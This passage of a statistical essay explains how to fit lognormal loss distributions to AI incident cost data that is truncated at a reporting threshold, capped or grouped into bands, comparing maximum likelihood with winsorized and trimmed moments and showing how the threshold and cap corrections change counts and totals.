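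The curvature of the log-likelihood at its peak gives the standard errors, since a flat peak means quite different parameters fit almost as well. With μ = 10, σ = 2, a threshold of $10,000 and a cap of $1 million, the formulas in Poudyal and colleagues give standard errors of about 0.67 for μ and 0.36 for σ from 100 recorded losses, compared with 0.20 and 0.14 from 100 losses with no threshold or cap. The true median is about $22,000, and a 95% range for its estimate is roughly $6,000 to $82,000. The errors in μ and σ tend to have opposite signs (their correlation is about −0.9), so a fit that puts the median too low usually makes the spread too wide.

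These standard errors assume the losses are lognormal. Maximum likelihood is also sensitive to outliers, which is the main argument for winsorized moments.

### When no solution exists

Sometimes the search never reaches a peak. Ergashev, Pavlikov and colleagues (2016), in *Estimation of Truncated Data Samples in Operational Risk Modeling*, cite reports from banking of likelihood surfaces that keep ascending and have no global solution. For a lognormal with a threshold and no capped records, a simple check shows in advance whether this will happen:

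1. Divide each loss by the threshold and take the logarithm.
2. Compute the mean and the standard deviation of these values, dividing by n rather than n − 1.
3. If the standard deviation is at least as large as the mean, no lognormal maximises the likelihood.

Del Castillo (1994) proved in *The Singly Truncated Normal Distribution* that the likelihood equations have a solution if and only if the sample's standard deviation is smaller than its mean distance from the cut-off, and that this solution is unique. With no capped records, the equations require the fitted curve to have the same mean and standard deviation as the sample. In a normal distribution cut off on the left, the standard deviation is always smaller than the mean distance from the cut-off, so no such distribution can match a sample in which it is larger.

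The search then keeps raising σ and lowering μ to get a closer fit. In the limit, the logarithm of the ratio of loss to threshold has an exponential distribution, so the losses have a Pareto distribution, in which the share of losses above x is (d/x)^α. The index α is one divided by the mean from step 2. If α is 1 or less, the Pareto distribution has an infinite mean.

The limit is also useless for estimating frequency. As the search approaches it, the estimated share of incidents below the threshold approaches 100%, and the estimated number of missing incidents grows without bound.

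The six invented incidents show how easily this can happen. Four exceed the $10,000 threshold. If the airline's $2,000,000 loss is known exactly, the natural logarithms of those four losses divided by the threshold are 0.34, 1.25, 2.20 and 5.30, with a mean of 2.27 and a standard deviation of 1.87. The sample passes the test, but the fit is poor. It has a σ of about 3.8 and a median loss of about $850, and it puts 74% of incidents below the threshold, although only two of the six were.

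With the airline's loss capped at $1,000,000, there is no solution at all. The check above doesn't apply to capped records, but the log-likelihood can be computed for larger and larger values of σ, each with the median that fits best:

| σ | Best-fitting median | Share of incidents below $10,000 | Log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | $10,900 | 49% | −6.42 |
| 5 | $49 | 86% | −6.21 |
| 10 | Less than a billionth of a dollar | 99.9% | −6.12 |
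| Pareto limit | – | Approaches 100% | −6.09 |

The limiting Pareto distribution has an index of 0.36, so its mean is infinite, but this is no reason to believe that the average AI incident has an infinite cost. The four records are only about 1.4 times as probable under the Pareto limit as under the lognormal with σ = 3, so they provide little evidence for one over the other. An optimiser may not report any of this. It may stop when the improvements in likelihood become small enough and return a huge σ and a tiny median as if they were ordinary estimates.

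The fit would have had a solution if the data had included a count of the small incidents. Suppose we also knew that two incidents cost $10,000 or less, but not their exact costs. The data would then be left-censored instead of truncated, and the fit would give μ = 10.16 and σ = 2.96. The median would be about $26,000, close to the $30,000 from the six full losses, although σ would still be well above their 2.27. Hadley and colleagues recommend that banks count the losses below the reporting threshold so that they can treat their data as censored. An AI company could provide this kind of count by logging every small failure, even without estimating what each one cost.

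Del Castillo estimated how often the fit fails by simulating 5,000 samples at each of several sizes from the limiting exponential distribution, which corresponds to Pareto losses. About 25% of samples of ten had no truncated normal solution, and the share rose to 36% for samples of 50. His large-sample approximation of this share tends towards one half. If the losses are Pareto, more data therefore doesn't make the fit more likely to succeed, because no lognormal is correct.

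If the losses are lognormal, more data helps, but a high threshold makes failure more likely. With μ = 10 and σ = 2, the true ratio of standard deviation to mean is 0.71 above a threshold of $10,000, 0.83 above $100,000 and 0.90 above $1 million. The closer the true ratio is to 1, the more likely a sample's ratio is to exceed 1 and the fit to fail. A high threshold leaves only the upper end of the lognormal, which looks much like a Pareto. Del Castillo and Puig (1999), in *The best test of exponentiality against singly truncated normal alternatives*, showed that the same ratio provides the most powerful unbiased test between the two shapes, so a sample ratio near 1 is a warning that the data may not distinguish them, even when a solution exists.

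Switching to another distribution may not avoid the problem. *Maximum likelihood estimation for left-truncated log-logistic distributions with a given truncation point* (Kreer, Kızılersü and colleagues, 2022) finds that the likelihood equations for the log-logistic, another common model for skewed losses, often have no solution even when the truncation is small. The fit then degenerates into a Pareto, too. Zhou, Giacometti and colleagues (2014) warn more generally that maximum likelihood may give very poor estimates when a sample is small and has a reporting threshold. They compare it with alternatives that include penalised likelihood, which penalises implausible parameter values. A penalty can ensure that a solution exists, but the estimates then depend partly on the penalty.

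Pueyo's parameters at least make the failure visible. He writes the log-density of a loss as a constant minus β ln x minus ψ(ln x)², where σ = 1/√(2ψ). On a log-log plot, β sets the slope and ψ sets how much the curve bends. A Pareto is a straight line, with ψ = 0, and as the fit approaches it, μ and σ diverge while β and ψ stay finite. An analyst who gets ψ = 0 can see that the data show no bend and report a Pareto for losses above the threshold, with no estimate below it.

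Hadley and colleagues also check the estimated share of losses below the threshold, and treat anything under 50% as reasonable. They call this stance conservative, and they meant it for banks. A public AI incident database could easily miss more than half of all incidents. If μ = 10 and σ = 2, a $100,000 threshold hides 78% of incidents, so the 50% rule would reject a correct fit. An estimate of 99.9% is still suspicious.

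### Losses recorded in bands

Many sources give only bands. Poudyal (2024), in *Robust Estimation of the Tail Index of a Single Parameter Pareto Distribution*, says that data vendors and public databases group losses to protect policyholders' privacy. AI incident databases do it because nobody knows the exact amounts. Either way, the data reduce to a count for each band, and the log-likelihood becomes

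ℓ(μ, σ) = Σ over bands of (count in band) × ln[(F(upper edge) − F(lower edge)) / (1 − F(d))].

The proportions in K bands must add up to one, so only K − 1 of them are free to vary. A lognormal has two parameters, μ and σ, so two bands aren't enough to estimate it. Three bands normally determine both parameters exactly, which leaves nothing for checking whether the lognormal fits, so that check needs at least four bands.

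These fits assume that the cut-offs are known in dollars. If a scale runs from "minor" to "severe" without amounts, each cut-off is another unknown. K bands give only K − 1 free proportions, from which we would have to estimate K − 1 cut-offs as well as μ and σ. Any lognormal can then fit the data perfectly with suitably chosen cut-offs.

Suppose a database has no reporting threshold, and 60% of its losses are below $100,000, 30% are between $100,000 and $1 million, and 10% are higher. The standard normal has 60% of its probability below 0.253 and 90% below 1.282, so

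(ln 100,000 − μ)/σ = 0.253
(ln 1,000,000 − μ)/σ = 1.282.

Subtracting one equation from the other gives σ = 2.303/1.028 = 2.24, where 2.303 is the natural logarithm of ten. Then μ = 11.513 − 0.253 × 2.24 = 10.95, so the median loss is about $56,700. The mean is about $696,000 and the 1% tail quantile is about $10.4 million. No optimiser is needed, because a curve that reproduces all the proportions exactly has the highest possible likelihood.

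The estimates can be imprecise even when the fit matches the proportions exactly. In a database of 100 incidents, the top band could easily have held seven or 13 incidents instead of ten. With 60 still in the lowest band, seven would give a σ of 1.88 and a mean of about $366,000, while 13 would give a σ of 2.64 and a mean of about $1.66 million. The median would change only from about $62,000 to $51,000. Adding or removing three incidents in the top band can therefore double or halve the estimated mean, with an exact fit in each case.

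A fourth band would let the analyst test the lognormal. The fitted curve puts about 1% of losses above $10 million. If the database split its top band there and four of the 100 incidents were above it, the analyst should suspect a heavier tail than the lognormal's, because a 1% chance per incident produces four or more only about 2% of the time.

### If the lowest band is under-reported

Small incidents are the most likely to be missing, so the 60% in the lowest band is the least reliable figure. It is safer to drop that band and treat $100,000 as the reporting threshold. Poudyal's rule for grouped data is to compare the observed shares with the band probabilities conditional on exceeding the deductible, which here is the reporting threshold.

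That leaves 40 of the 100 records, with 30 between $100,000 and $1 million and 10 above $1 million. These two bands give one free proportion, so the following lognormals all fit equally well.

| σ | Median loss | Mean loss | Share of incidents below $100,000 | Total incidents implied by the 40 records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | $260,000 | $800,000 | 26% | 54 |
| 2 | $100,000 | $740,000 | 50% | 80 |
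| 2.24 | $56,700 | $696,000 | 60% | 100 |
| 3 | $5,700 | $510,000 | 83% | 236 |

The median varies by a factor of more than 40 and the number of incidents by a factor of more than four. Software given these two bands will still return an answer, but which row that answer is closest to will depend on where the search started. Adding the under-reported band back with an unknown reporting probability doesn't help, because it adds one free proportion but also one more unknown.

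A Pareto distribution has one parameter once its starting point is fixed, so two bands are enough to fit it. Here a quarter of the losses above $100,000 exceed $1 million, which gives an index of 0.60. But the fitted distribution has an infinite mean and does not describe losses below $100,000.

Splitting the top band at $10 million would barely help to identify the right lognormal. Three usable bands give two free proportions, which is enough in principle, but the four curves in the table predict that only 0.4, 0.9, 1.0 and 1.5 of the 40 recorded losses would be above $10 million. The estimate would therefore depend largely on whether one such loss happened to occur. The number of bands determines whether a fit is possible, but the quality of the fit depends more on the number of records in the band with the fewest.

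### What the Tracker's scale would permit

By this count, the MIT AI Incident Tracker looks promising. Its financial scale has four levels above $10,000, after excluding level 1, which includes incidents with no financial loss. Four levels give three free proportions, enough to fit a lognormal and test the fit.

The first difficulty is that the scale has no level for losses between $10 billion and $100 billion. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the expert survey that published the scale's criteria, explains that level 5 originally started at $10 billion. Six experts who tested the questionnaire thought this too low relative to the other levels, so the researchers raised it and accepted the gap. The gap matters little in a survey of opinions, but a likelihood needs a band for every possible loss. The obvious remedy is to merge levels 4 and 5 into "$100 million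 or more", which leaves three bands, just enough to estimate μ and σ but not enough to test the fit.

The bands are also too wide. If μ = 10 and σ = 2, only about two in every 100,000 losses above $10,000 would reach $100 million. Even with σ = 2.5, only about six in 10,000 would. The merged top band would almost always be empty in a database of this size, and an empty band gives only a loose upper limit on σ. The analyst would effectively have just two bands, levels 2 and 3, and would again face a table of very different curves that fit about equally well. If the levels above $10,000 had been a factor of 10 apart instead of 100, then with σ = 2 about 66% of the losses would fall in the lowest of them, 30% in the next and 4% in the one after. That would give a much better basis for a fit without adding any levels.

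The actual ratings have the opposite problem, because the export behind *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* has ten direct financial ratings of 5. At most 332 of its 1,498 incidents are at levels 2 to 5, and the number may be lower because the export also uses a rating of 0. If these ratings are right, at least 3% of the losses above $10,000 also exceed $100 billion. With μ = 10, that requires a σ of about 7.2 and implies a mean loss of around $4 quadrillion, many times the world's annual output. Maximum likelihood would treat the ten implausible ratings as correct and distort the whole fitted curve, so someone would have to read those incidents before fitting anything.

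The likelihood can allow for rating errors if their rates are known. For example, the probability that a record shows level 3 becomes the probability that the loss belongs at level 3 and was rated correctly, plus the probability that it belongs at another level and was rated 3 by mistake. The band counts have no free proportions left for estimating the error rates, so the rates would have to come from a sample of incidents that people had also rated by hand. Mylius's overall error estimate from spot checks isn't detailed enough, because it doesn't give the direction of the errors or a separate rate for each level.

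With the present scale, an analyst could at most take σ from another source of loss data and estimate μ from the split between levels 2 and 3. The Tracker might be more useful for finding incidents with a financial loss, whose amounts the analyst could then look up. Even a few dozen exact losses would give a much better estimate of σ than several hundred records in bands this wide.

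## Fitting by winsorized moments

Winsorizing data means replacing the most extreme observations with the nearest retained value, which on its own distorts the average. *Towards Optimal Estimators for Randomized Control Trials* (2026) describes winsorizing experimental results, typically at the 1st and 99th percentiles. This reduces variance, but the paper notes that it also causes bias because it changes the quantity being estimated. The average of winsorized losses estimates the mean of winsorized losses, not the mean of the actual losses an insurer has to pay.

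The method of winsorized moments avoids this problem by winsorizing the model as well as the data. It computes the winsorized averages of a lognormal with given μ and σ, then finds the μ and σ for which they match the winsorized averages of the data. Poudyal, Zhao and Brazauskas extended the method from complete data to losses with a threshold and a cap.

### The steps

1. Take the logarithm of each recorded loss and sort the results.
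2. Choose a lower proportion a and an upper proportion b, with b large enough to include every capped record.
3. Replace the lowest share a of the values with the next value up, and the highest share b with the next value down.
4. Compute the mean Ŵ₁ of the resulting values and the mean Ŵ₂ of their squares.
5. Find the μ and σ for which a lognormal with the same threshold, winsorized in the same proportions, has the same two averages.
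6. Check that the fitted model puts no more than a share b of recorded losses above the cap. If it puts more there, raise b and repeat.

Step 5 needs a formula for the model's averages. With γ = (ln d − μ)/σ as before, a share s of recorded losses falls below the point z(s) = Φ⁻¹(s + (1 − s)Φ(γ)) on the standard normal scale. Then define, for k = 1 and 2,

c_k = a·z(a)^k + ∫ z(s)^k ds + b·z(1 − b)^k, with the integral running from a to 1 − b.

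The winsorized model has a mean of μ + σc₁ and a mean square of μ² + 2μσc₁ + σ²c₂. Setting these equal to Ŵ₁ and Ŵ₂ gives

σ = √[(Ŵ₂ − Ŵ₁²) / (c₂ − c₁²)]
μ = Ŵ₁ − c₁σ.

Because c₁ and c₂ depend on γ, and therefore on μ and σ, the analyst has to iterate. Poudyal and colleagues start from μ = Ŵ₁ and σ = √(Ŵ₂ − Ŵ₁²). If the data include a count of the small incidents, the formulas give μ and σ directly, because c₁ and c₂ then depend only on a and b, though a has to cover the small incidents too.

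The check in step 6 matters because the formulas assume that every retained value lies below the cap, and a b that covers the capped records in the data can still be too small for the fitted model. *On the Asymptotic Normality of Trimmed and Winsorized L-statistics* (Poudyal, 2024) gives formulas for the large-sample variances of the averages, which are needed for confidence intervals.

### The four recorded incidents

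The threshold is $10,000, and the four records left from the six invented incidents are $14,000, $35,000, $90,000 and "$1,000,000 or more". One of the four is capped, so b = 25%. No records cluster at the threshold, so a can be zero.

Winsorizing replaces the airline's capped loss with the next value down, $90,000. The four log-losses are then 9.55, 10.46, 11.41 and 11.41. Their mean, 10.71, and standard deviation, 0.77, are the starting values for μ and σ. Substituting them into the formulas gives 10.80 and 1.07, a second round gives 10.71 and 1.18, and after about 20 rounds the estimates settle at μ = 10.40 and σ = 1.43.

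| Fit | σ | Median loss | 1% tail quantile | Share of incidents below $10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winsorized moments | 1.43 | $33,000 | $920,000 | 20% |
| Trimmed moments | 2.06 | $19,000 | $2.3 million | 38% |
| Maximum likelihood | No solution | – | – | – |
| All six full losses | 2.27 | $30,000 | $6.0 million | 33% (two of six) |

Winsorized moments give a fit for these records, where maximum likelihood had no solution, but the fit puts the 1% tail quantile at $920,000, although one of the four recorded losses was at least $1 million. Under the fitted model, only about 1% of recorded losses should exceed the cap. The check in step 6 misses this problem because it only flags a share that is too high.

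The method found a solution by ignoring most of the information in the capped record. It uses the fact that the airline lost more than $90,000, but not that the loss was over $1 million. A record of "$200,000 or more" would have produced the same fit. With hundreds of records, the largest exact loss would usually be close to the cap, so this would hardly matter. But a file of AI losses with dollar amounts could easily be small enough for it to matter a lot.

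### Trimmed moments and the cost of robustness

The method of trimmed moments discards the extreme records instead of replacing them, and compares the rest with a model trimmed the same way. In the example, it uses only the three exact losses. Its tail quantile is closer to the one from the full data, but this is mostly luck with only three losses.

Statisticians usually compare such methods by their efficiency relative to maximum likelihood in large samples. An efficiency of 94% means that 100 records give about as much precision on μ and σ together as 94 records do with maximum likelihood. Poudyal and colleagues calculated this efficiency for a lognormal with σ = 2 and about 5% of losses below the threshold. In the case below, the cap affects 10% of recorded losses, and neither method alters the low end (a = 0).

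| Share replaced or discarded at the top | Winsorized moments | Trimmed moments |
|---|---|---|
| 10% (capped records only) | 99.9% | 94.2% |
| 15% | 93.6% | 86.6% |
| 25% | 81.1% | 72.8% |

Winsorized moments do better than trimmed moments in every row because they still count the extreme records as large, whereas trimming discards those records. The 99.9% is not very surprising, because if b exactly matches the capped share, the replacement value in a large sample is practically the cap itself, and the method uses nearly the same information as maximum likelihood.

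For the same reason, the 99.9% setting can't offer much extra robustness. An estimator almost as precise as maximum likelihood has to respond to the data in almost the same way, at least in large samples when the losses are lognormal. Setting b above the capped share gives real protection but loses precision, as the table shows. Poudyal and Brazauskas give a and b as the method's breakdown points, the shares of records at each end that could be badly wrong without moving the estimates arbitrarily far. But capped records use up part of b. If 10% of records have capped amounts and b is 15%, only five percentage points are left for exact losses recorded as far too large.

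These efficiencies also depend on the threshold. Poudyal and colleagues calculated that the efficiencies change without a consistent pattern as the deductible rises, so the 99.9% efficiency may not hold for an AI database that misses a third or more of all incidents.

### Simulations and a moving outlier

Poudyal and colleagues also ran simulations with 10,000 samples each of 100, 500 and 1,000 records. The losses came from a lognormal with σ = 2, about 5% of them fell below the threshold, and the cap affected either 1% or 5%. With 100 records, the winsorized estimates of μ and σ were on average within about 2% of the true values. With 500 or more, the bias was almost zero. The efficiencies were also close to the theoretical ones. With a cap affecting 1% of losses and b = 10%, efficiency was 86% for 100 records and 89% for 500, compared with a theoretical 89.2%.

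The main exception came when b equalled the expected capped share of 5%, where simulated efficiency was about 110%, apparently better than maximum likelihood. Poudyal and colleagues don't treat this as a real gain, because the capped share varies from sample to sample, and in many samples it exceeded b and the formulas no longer applied. When b is fixed in advance, they recommend setting it at least two standard errors above the expected capped share. For 100 records and a 5% capped share, that means a b of at least 9.4%. An analyst with one data set can count the capped records instead.

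All these samples were lognormal and free of errors, so they show that the method works under its assumptions but not that it is robust. To test robustness, the study added one loss to a sample of 100 losses between a threshold of 100 and a cap of 2,500, then moved this extra loss step by step from the threshold to the cap. At each position it recalculated the mean, the 1% tail quantile and two other measures of risk.

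The maximum likelihood estimates changed whenever the added loss moved and jumped when it reached the cap. The winsorized estimates stopped changing once the added loss was well above the value that replaces the extremes. With b = 10%, they were flat over about a third of the range, and with b = 20%, over about 63%. Trimmed estimates behaved much the same way. In a second test, on data that included a count of the small losses, the maximum likelihood estimates also jumped at the cap, and the winsorized and trimmed estimates were again flat over part of the range.

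The jump may be justified, because a loss of exactly 2,499 is very different evidence from a loss of "2,500 or more", which could be 50,000. The estimated tail should move if the capped record is genuine but preferably not if it is a mistake, and the test can't distinguish the two cases. Poudyal and colleagues report that the robust estimates of the tail were closer to the true values at most positions of the added loss, but this comes from a single sample of 100.

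### The 1,500 indemnity losses

The study's real data are 1,500 US indemnity losses, which actuaries have used as a test case for decades. Poudyal and colleagues applied a $500 deductible and a $100,000 limit to the amounts in the original file. The deductible removed 49 losses, leaving 1,451, and the limit capped 152 of those. They then used each fit to estimate the average payment per claim.

| Fit to the 1,451 records | σ | Efficiency | Average payment |
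|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood | 1.59 | 100% | $26,750 |
| Winsorized, top 150 | 1.59 | 99% | $26,710 |
| Winsorized, top 300 | 1.57 | 88% | $26,560 |
| Winsorized, top 700 | 1.58 | 57% | $27,010 |
| Winsorized, top 650 and bottom 650 | 1.61 | 24% | $25,980 |
| Trimmed, top 150 | 1.56 | 94% | $26,340 |
| Trimmed, top 650 and bottom 650 | 2.09 | 24% | $30,380 |

With light winsorizing, the two methods differ by $40. Strictly speaking, replacing the top 150 records breaks the paper's rule, because 152 records are capped. The other two are treated as losses of exactly $100,000, which makes no practical difference. Replacing the top 200 satisfies the rule and gives $26,640. Composite lognormal-Pareto fits also gave payments within about $150 of the maximum likelihood figure.

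Heavy winsorizing is riskier. In a version of the data that counts the 49 small losses, maximum likelihood gives an average payment of $26,000 and a σ of 1.64. Winsorizing 700 of the 1,500 records at each end raises these estimates to $31,400 and 2.26. Only the middle 100 losses then keep their original values, and a standard goodness-of-fit test rejects the fitted curve.

The average payment is much less sensitive to σ than the mean of the full losses, though, because no payment can exceed the limit. The published estimates imply a mean loss of about $46,000 under maximum likelihood and $155,000 under the heaviest winsorizing, so an error that adds a fifth to the average payment more than triples the mean loss. The close agreement between the lightly winsorized fit and maximum likelihood is good evidence about payments up to $100,000, but much weaker evidence about losses above that.

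### Are the extreme AI incidents mistakes?

A robust method suits AI incident data because one wrong figure can dominate a small data set. News reports confuse currencies, quote claimed damages instead of the loss, or count a fall in a company's share price as the cost of a chatbot error. Winsorizing would reduce a $50,000 loss entered as $50 million to the upper cutoff, as long as the winsorized proportion b was large enough to include it.

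However, winsorizing protects only against errors at the ends of the data. If someone enters a $35,000 loss as $350,000, the wrong amount may well fall within the retained range, where the method uses it unchanged.

The case against winsorizing is that the largest incidents may be the ones we most need to learn about. *Statistics of Extremes for the Insurance Industry* instead fits the tail to the largest claims. It also notes that signs of an upper limit on losses may appear in only a few of the top data points, which winsorizing replaces. In the Wisconsin property fund's data, for example, a fit that limited the influence of the one policyholder with very large claims would describe the others better but could badly underestimate the fund's costs. AI incidents may have a similar pattern if most are isolated errors and a few are failures of a model that thousands of companies use.

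Winsorizing a capped record discards no exact amount, because the record doesn't contain one, and maximum likelihood can't recover the airline's exact loss either. This is a fair defense of winsorizing if there are many records, they share one cap, and b is barely above the capped share. In a small sample, as the four-incident example shows, the method also discards the fact that the loss passed the cap. Any b above the capped share discards exact amounts just below the cap, which are the best evidence of how quickly losses thin out near the top.

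How much robustness is worth also depends on whether anyone can check the data. An insurer with 100,000 claims can't reread them all, so it makes sense to limit how much any one claim can distort the fit. A file of AI incidents with dollar amounts might have a few dozen entries, most backed by news reports or court filings. An analyst can read the ten largest in an afternoon, correct the mistakes and keep the real losses. Winsorized moments are probably more useful here as a check than as the main estimate. If they give a much lower σ than maximum likelihood, the largest records are raising the maximum likelihood estimate, and someone should read them first.

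### Why bands and mixed caps cause trouble

The method is hard to apply in practice because it needs exact amounts throughout the middle of the range. Step 4 averages the log-losses, but a record of "$10,000 to $1 million" has no single log-loss. That band is 4.6 wide on the log scale, so if a fifth of the records have only this band, the average log-loss over all records could be anywhere in a range of 0.92, which is a factor of 2.5 in dollars. Using the midpoint of the band for each of these records would give a definite answer, but it would hide the spread within the band that σ is supposed to measure.

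Purely banded data are harder to handle. In *Robust Estimation of the Tail Index of a Single Parameter Pareto Distribution*, Poudyal (2024) assumes that losses are spread evenly within each band. That assumption can't be applied to an open-ended top band such as "$1 million or more", so b has to cover every loss in that band. Because the share of losses in the top band varies between samples, the statistical theory for a fixed b becomes very complicated, if not intractable.

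Poudyal's alternative cuts the data at fixed amounts instead of fixed proportions. The idea comes from *Truncated, Censored, and Actuarial Payment-type Moments for Robust Fitting* (2021), which was written for complete data. The 2024 version for banded data handles only a Pareto distribution with one unknown parameter. In the published calculations, its efficiency relative to maximum likelihood was at most 49%, and it fell to about 35% when the top 10% was cut off. Of these methods, only maximum likelihood makes sense for fitting a lognormal to the MIT AI Incident Tracker's wide bands.

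Records with different caps are another problem, because winsorizing depends on rank. Suppose one source records a loss as "$120,000 or more" because $120,000 was the vendor's contractual maximum, and another gives an exact loss of $500,000. We don't know which was larger, so we can't sort them. The analyst could treat every loss above $120,000 as capped, but if μ = 10, σ = 2 and the threshold is $10,000, this raises the capped share from about 4% to 30% of records. The formulas also assume a single threshold, so an analyst combining sources with different thresholds has to raise them all to the highest, whereas maximum likelihood requires neither a common cap nor a common threshold.

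### Smoother weights and unequal trimming

Winsorizing treats a record just inside the retained range very differently from one just outside it. Poudyal, Aryal and Pokhrel (2024), in *L-estimation of Claim Severity Models Weighted by Kumaraswamy Density*, replace the sharp boundary with weights that change gradually with rank. For a record at rank u, from 0 for the smallest loss to 1 for the largest, the weight is

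J(u) = pq·u^(p−1)·(1 − u^p)^(q−1).

The analyst chooses p and q. Setting both to 1 gives every record the same weight, which is equivalent to maximum likelihood for complete lognormal data. Values slightly above 1 reduce the weight of both ends a little. With p = 1.2 and q = 1.3, efficiency is 97.4%, but with both at 5 it is only 55.5%.

To test the weights, the study used the same 1,500 indemnity losses, without a deductible or limit, and raised the largest from $2,173,595 to $10 million. On the full data this hardly affected any of the fits; under maximum likelihood, for example, σ rose from 1.638 to 1.641. In a random subsample of 50 that included the largest loss, σ rose from 1.43 to 1.55 under maximum likelihood but stayed at 1.15 with p = 1.4 and q = 14, which puts very little weight on large losses. The paper's efficiency table doesn't include this choice, but nearby choices have efficiencies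 of 25% and 45%.

The paper describes the fit with the milder weights, p = 1.1 and q = 1.2, as unaffected by the change, but its table shows σ rising from 0.74 to 0.89, a bigger increase than under maximum likelihood. A σ of 0.74 is also suspiciously low for weights so close to equal. The likely cause is that the 50 weights add up to about 0.8% more than they should. The variance formula subtracts the square of an average log-loss of about 9.5, so this small excess lowers the variance by roughly 0.75. Rescaling the weights to average 1 should fix this.

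*Robust and Computationally Efficient Trimmed L-Moments Estimation for Parametric Distributions* (Poudyal, Zhao and Sitaula, 2025) keeps the sharp boundary but allows different trimming proportions for the mean and the mean square, because squaring changes the order of data that lie on both sides of zero. In a sample running from −15 to 12, trimming a fifth from each end removes 9 and 12 if done before squaring, but −2 and 3 if done after. Unequal proportions can make both trims remove the same observations.

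This unequal trimming improves efficiency slightly when the true mean is near zero, from 87.2% to 88.3% in one case with a standard deviation of 3. With a mean of 10, its efficiency is only 20.6%. That is a serious drawback for losses, because the log-mean depends on the unit of money. A log-mean of 10 in dollars is about 3.1 in thousands of dollars, so the precision of the estimates would depend on the analyst's choice of unit. Some samples also give no positive value of σ, so the analyst has to choose new proportions.

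Both newer methods were designed for complete data, and neither paper derives the formulas for data with a reporting threshold and a cap. For now, an analyst who wants a robust lognormal fit to such data would have to use ordinary trimmed or winsorized moments.

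## How much the corrections change the estimates

Suppose AI incidents have a median loss of $50,000 and a log-standard deviation of 2. A database with a reporting threshold of $50,000 and a cap of $1 million records 100 incidents a year. Because we know the true distribution in this example, we can calculate each fit's error in a very large sample, ignoring the instability of small samples.

The reporting threshold equals the median loss, so half of all incidents are missing from the database. About 6.7% of all incidents cost more than $1 million. They make up 13.4% of the records, and the database lists each of their losses only as "$1 million or more".

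### What the naive fit finds

A naive fit uses the mean and standard deviation of the recorded log-losses as μ and σ. Each log-loss can be written as μ + σZ, where Z has a standard normal distribution. The database contains only incidents with Z above γ = (ln d − μ)/σ, and the cap applies when Z is at least ξ = (ln u − μ)/σ. Here γ = 0 and ξ = 1.498.

Take the threshold alone first. The recorded values of Z follow a normal distribution cut off at γ, with

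mean = h(γ)
variance = 1 + γh(γ) − h(γ)²,

where h(γ) = φ(γ)/(1 − Φ(γ)) as before. Chernobai, Menn and colleagues (2004), in *A Note on the Estimation of the Frequency and Severity Distribution*, give the same formulas for bank losses. With γ = 0, the mean is 0.798 and the standard deviation 0.603. The true log-mean is ln 50,000 = 10.82, so the naive fit gives 10.82 + 2 × 0.798 = 12.42 and a log-standard deviation of 2 × 0.603 = 1.21. That means a median of about $247,000 and a 99% quantile of $4.1 million, against a true $5.2 million.

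The cap then pulls every Z above ξ down to ξ. With c for the capped share of records (0.134), the mean A and the mean square B of the recorded values become

A = [φ(γ) − φ(ξ)]/(1 − Φ(γ)) + cξ
B = [Φ(ξ) − Φ(γ) + γφ(γ) − ξφ(ξ)]/(1 − Φ(γ)) + cξ².

Here A is 0.739 and B is 0.778. The naive log-mean is μ + σA = 12.30, and the naive log-standard deviation is σ√(B − A²) = 0.96. The naive median is about $219,000, more than four times the true median, and the naive 99% quantile is $2.1 million, 40% of the true one. The cap hardly affects the median but halves the 99% quantile.

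### From 100 records to 200 incidents

Shevchenko (2008), in *Implementing Loss Distribution Approach for Operational Risk*, sets out the standard correction for frequency. If incidents arrive at random at a rate of λ a year, and each has the same chance 1 − F(d) of exceeding the threshold, then recorded incidents arrive at a rate of λ(1 − F(d)). To recover λ, we divide the recorded rate by the chance of exceeding the threshold:

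λ = 100/0.5 = 200 incidents a year.

F has to come from a fit that allows for the threshold. The naive curve puts only 6% of losses below $50,000, so dividing the observed count by 0.94 gives 107 incidents instead of 200. Moscadelli, Chernobai and Rachev (2005), in *Treatment of incomplete data in the field of operational risk*, list this combination of a naive severity fit and an adjusted frequency as one of four approaches open to banks. They consider it better than no correction, but in this example it recovers only seven of the 100 missing incidents.

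Even with the correct F, the result is uncertain. Chance alone would typically make the recorded count vary by about ten from year to year, and dividing by one half doubles that to 20. Errors in F(d) can matter far more. Hadley and colleagues simulated 2,000 samples, each with 14 years of losses at about 100 a year, from a heavy-tailed distribution. They removed the smallest losses and fitted the correct type of distribution to the rest. When 20% of losses were missing, the average estimate of the missing share was 39.8%, counting only the 860 samples in which the fitting software converged. That estimate would turn 100 records into 166 incidents instead of 125. When the fits also used a count of the small losses, the average estimate was 20%, with a standard deviation of about one percentage point.

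*Model Uncertainty in Operational Risk Modeling Due to Data Truncation* (2017) tests the correction on 75 real legal losses by hiding those below $195,000, which leaves 54, and then predicting the hidden ones. Eight of the hidden losses lie between $150,000 and $175,000. The naive fits predicted about 2.7 losses in that range, while the 95% interval from the best corrected fit included eight. But the same corrected fit put the total number of losses at 262, far above the 75 in the file, although the file may itself leave out small losses. A correction can evidently work well just below the threshold and still give a doubtful total, because the total also includes losses far smaller than any in the data. Shevchenko advises "extreme caution" when a large proportion of losses is missing, and that advice would apply if half were missing.

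### Where the money is

The true mean loss is $369,000, so 200 incidents cost $73.9 million in an average year. The 100 recorded incidents account for $72.2 million of this. The 100 unrecorded ones cost about $17,000 on average and add only $1.7 million.

The cap matters much more. The 13.4 capped incidents cost $3.8 million each on average, but the database records each as $1 million. The recorded losses add up to $34.5 million, which leaves out about $37.7 million, more than half of what the recorded incidents really cost. A $10 million cap would leave out only about $11 million.

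Correcting for the reporting threshold therefore mainly changes the count and the median, while correcting for the cap mainly changes the mean and the total. The threshold correction matters most to a regulator who wants to know how often AI systems fail, and the cap correction to an insurer that covers the full cost of large failures. Mignola and Ugoccioni similarly find, in *Effect of a data collection threshold in the loss distribution approach*, that leaving out bank losses below the threshold causes no large error in the expected annual loss or its quantiles, even when the threshold is fairly high.

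The naive fit puts the mean loss per incident at $348,000, only 6% below the true $369,000. This close match doesn't show that the naive fit is adequate, because two errors happen to cancel. Leaving out the small incidents raises the average loss from $369,000 to $722,000, and the cap then lowers it to $345,000, close to the fitted mean. With a cap of $10 million, the naive mean would be about $497,000.

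The cancellation doesn't carry over to the annual total, because the naive count is still 100. Multiplying it by $348,000 gives $34.8 million, less than half the true total. Using the correct mean with the uncorrected count is hardly better, at $36.9 million. The true mean of $369,000 averages over all incidents, including small ones, so it must be multiplied by a count of all incidents. An analyst who keeps the count of 100 needs the mean of losses above the threshold, which is $722,000.

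### Correcting only one gap

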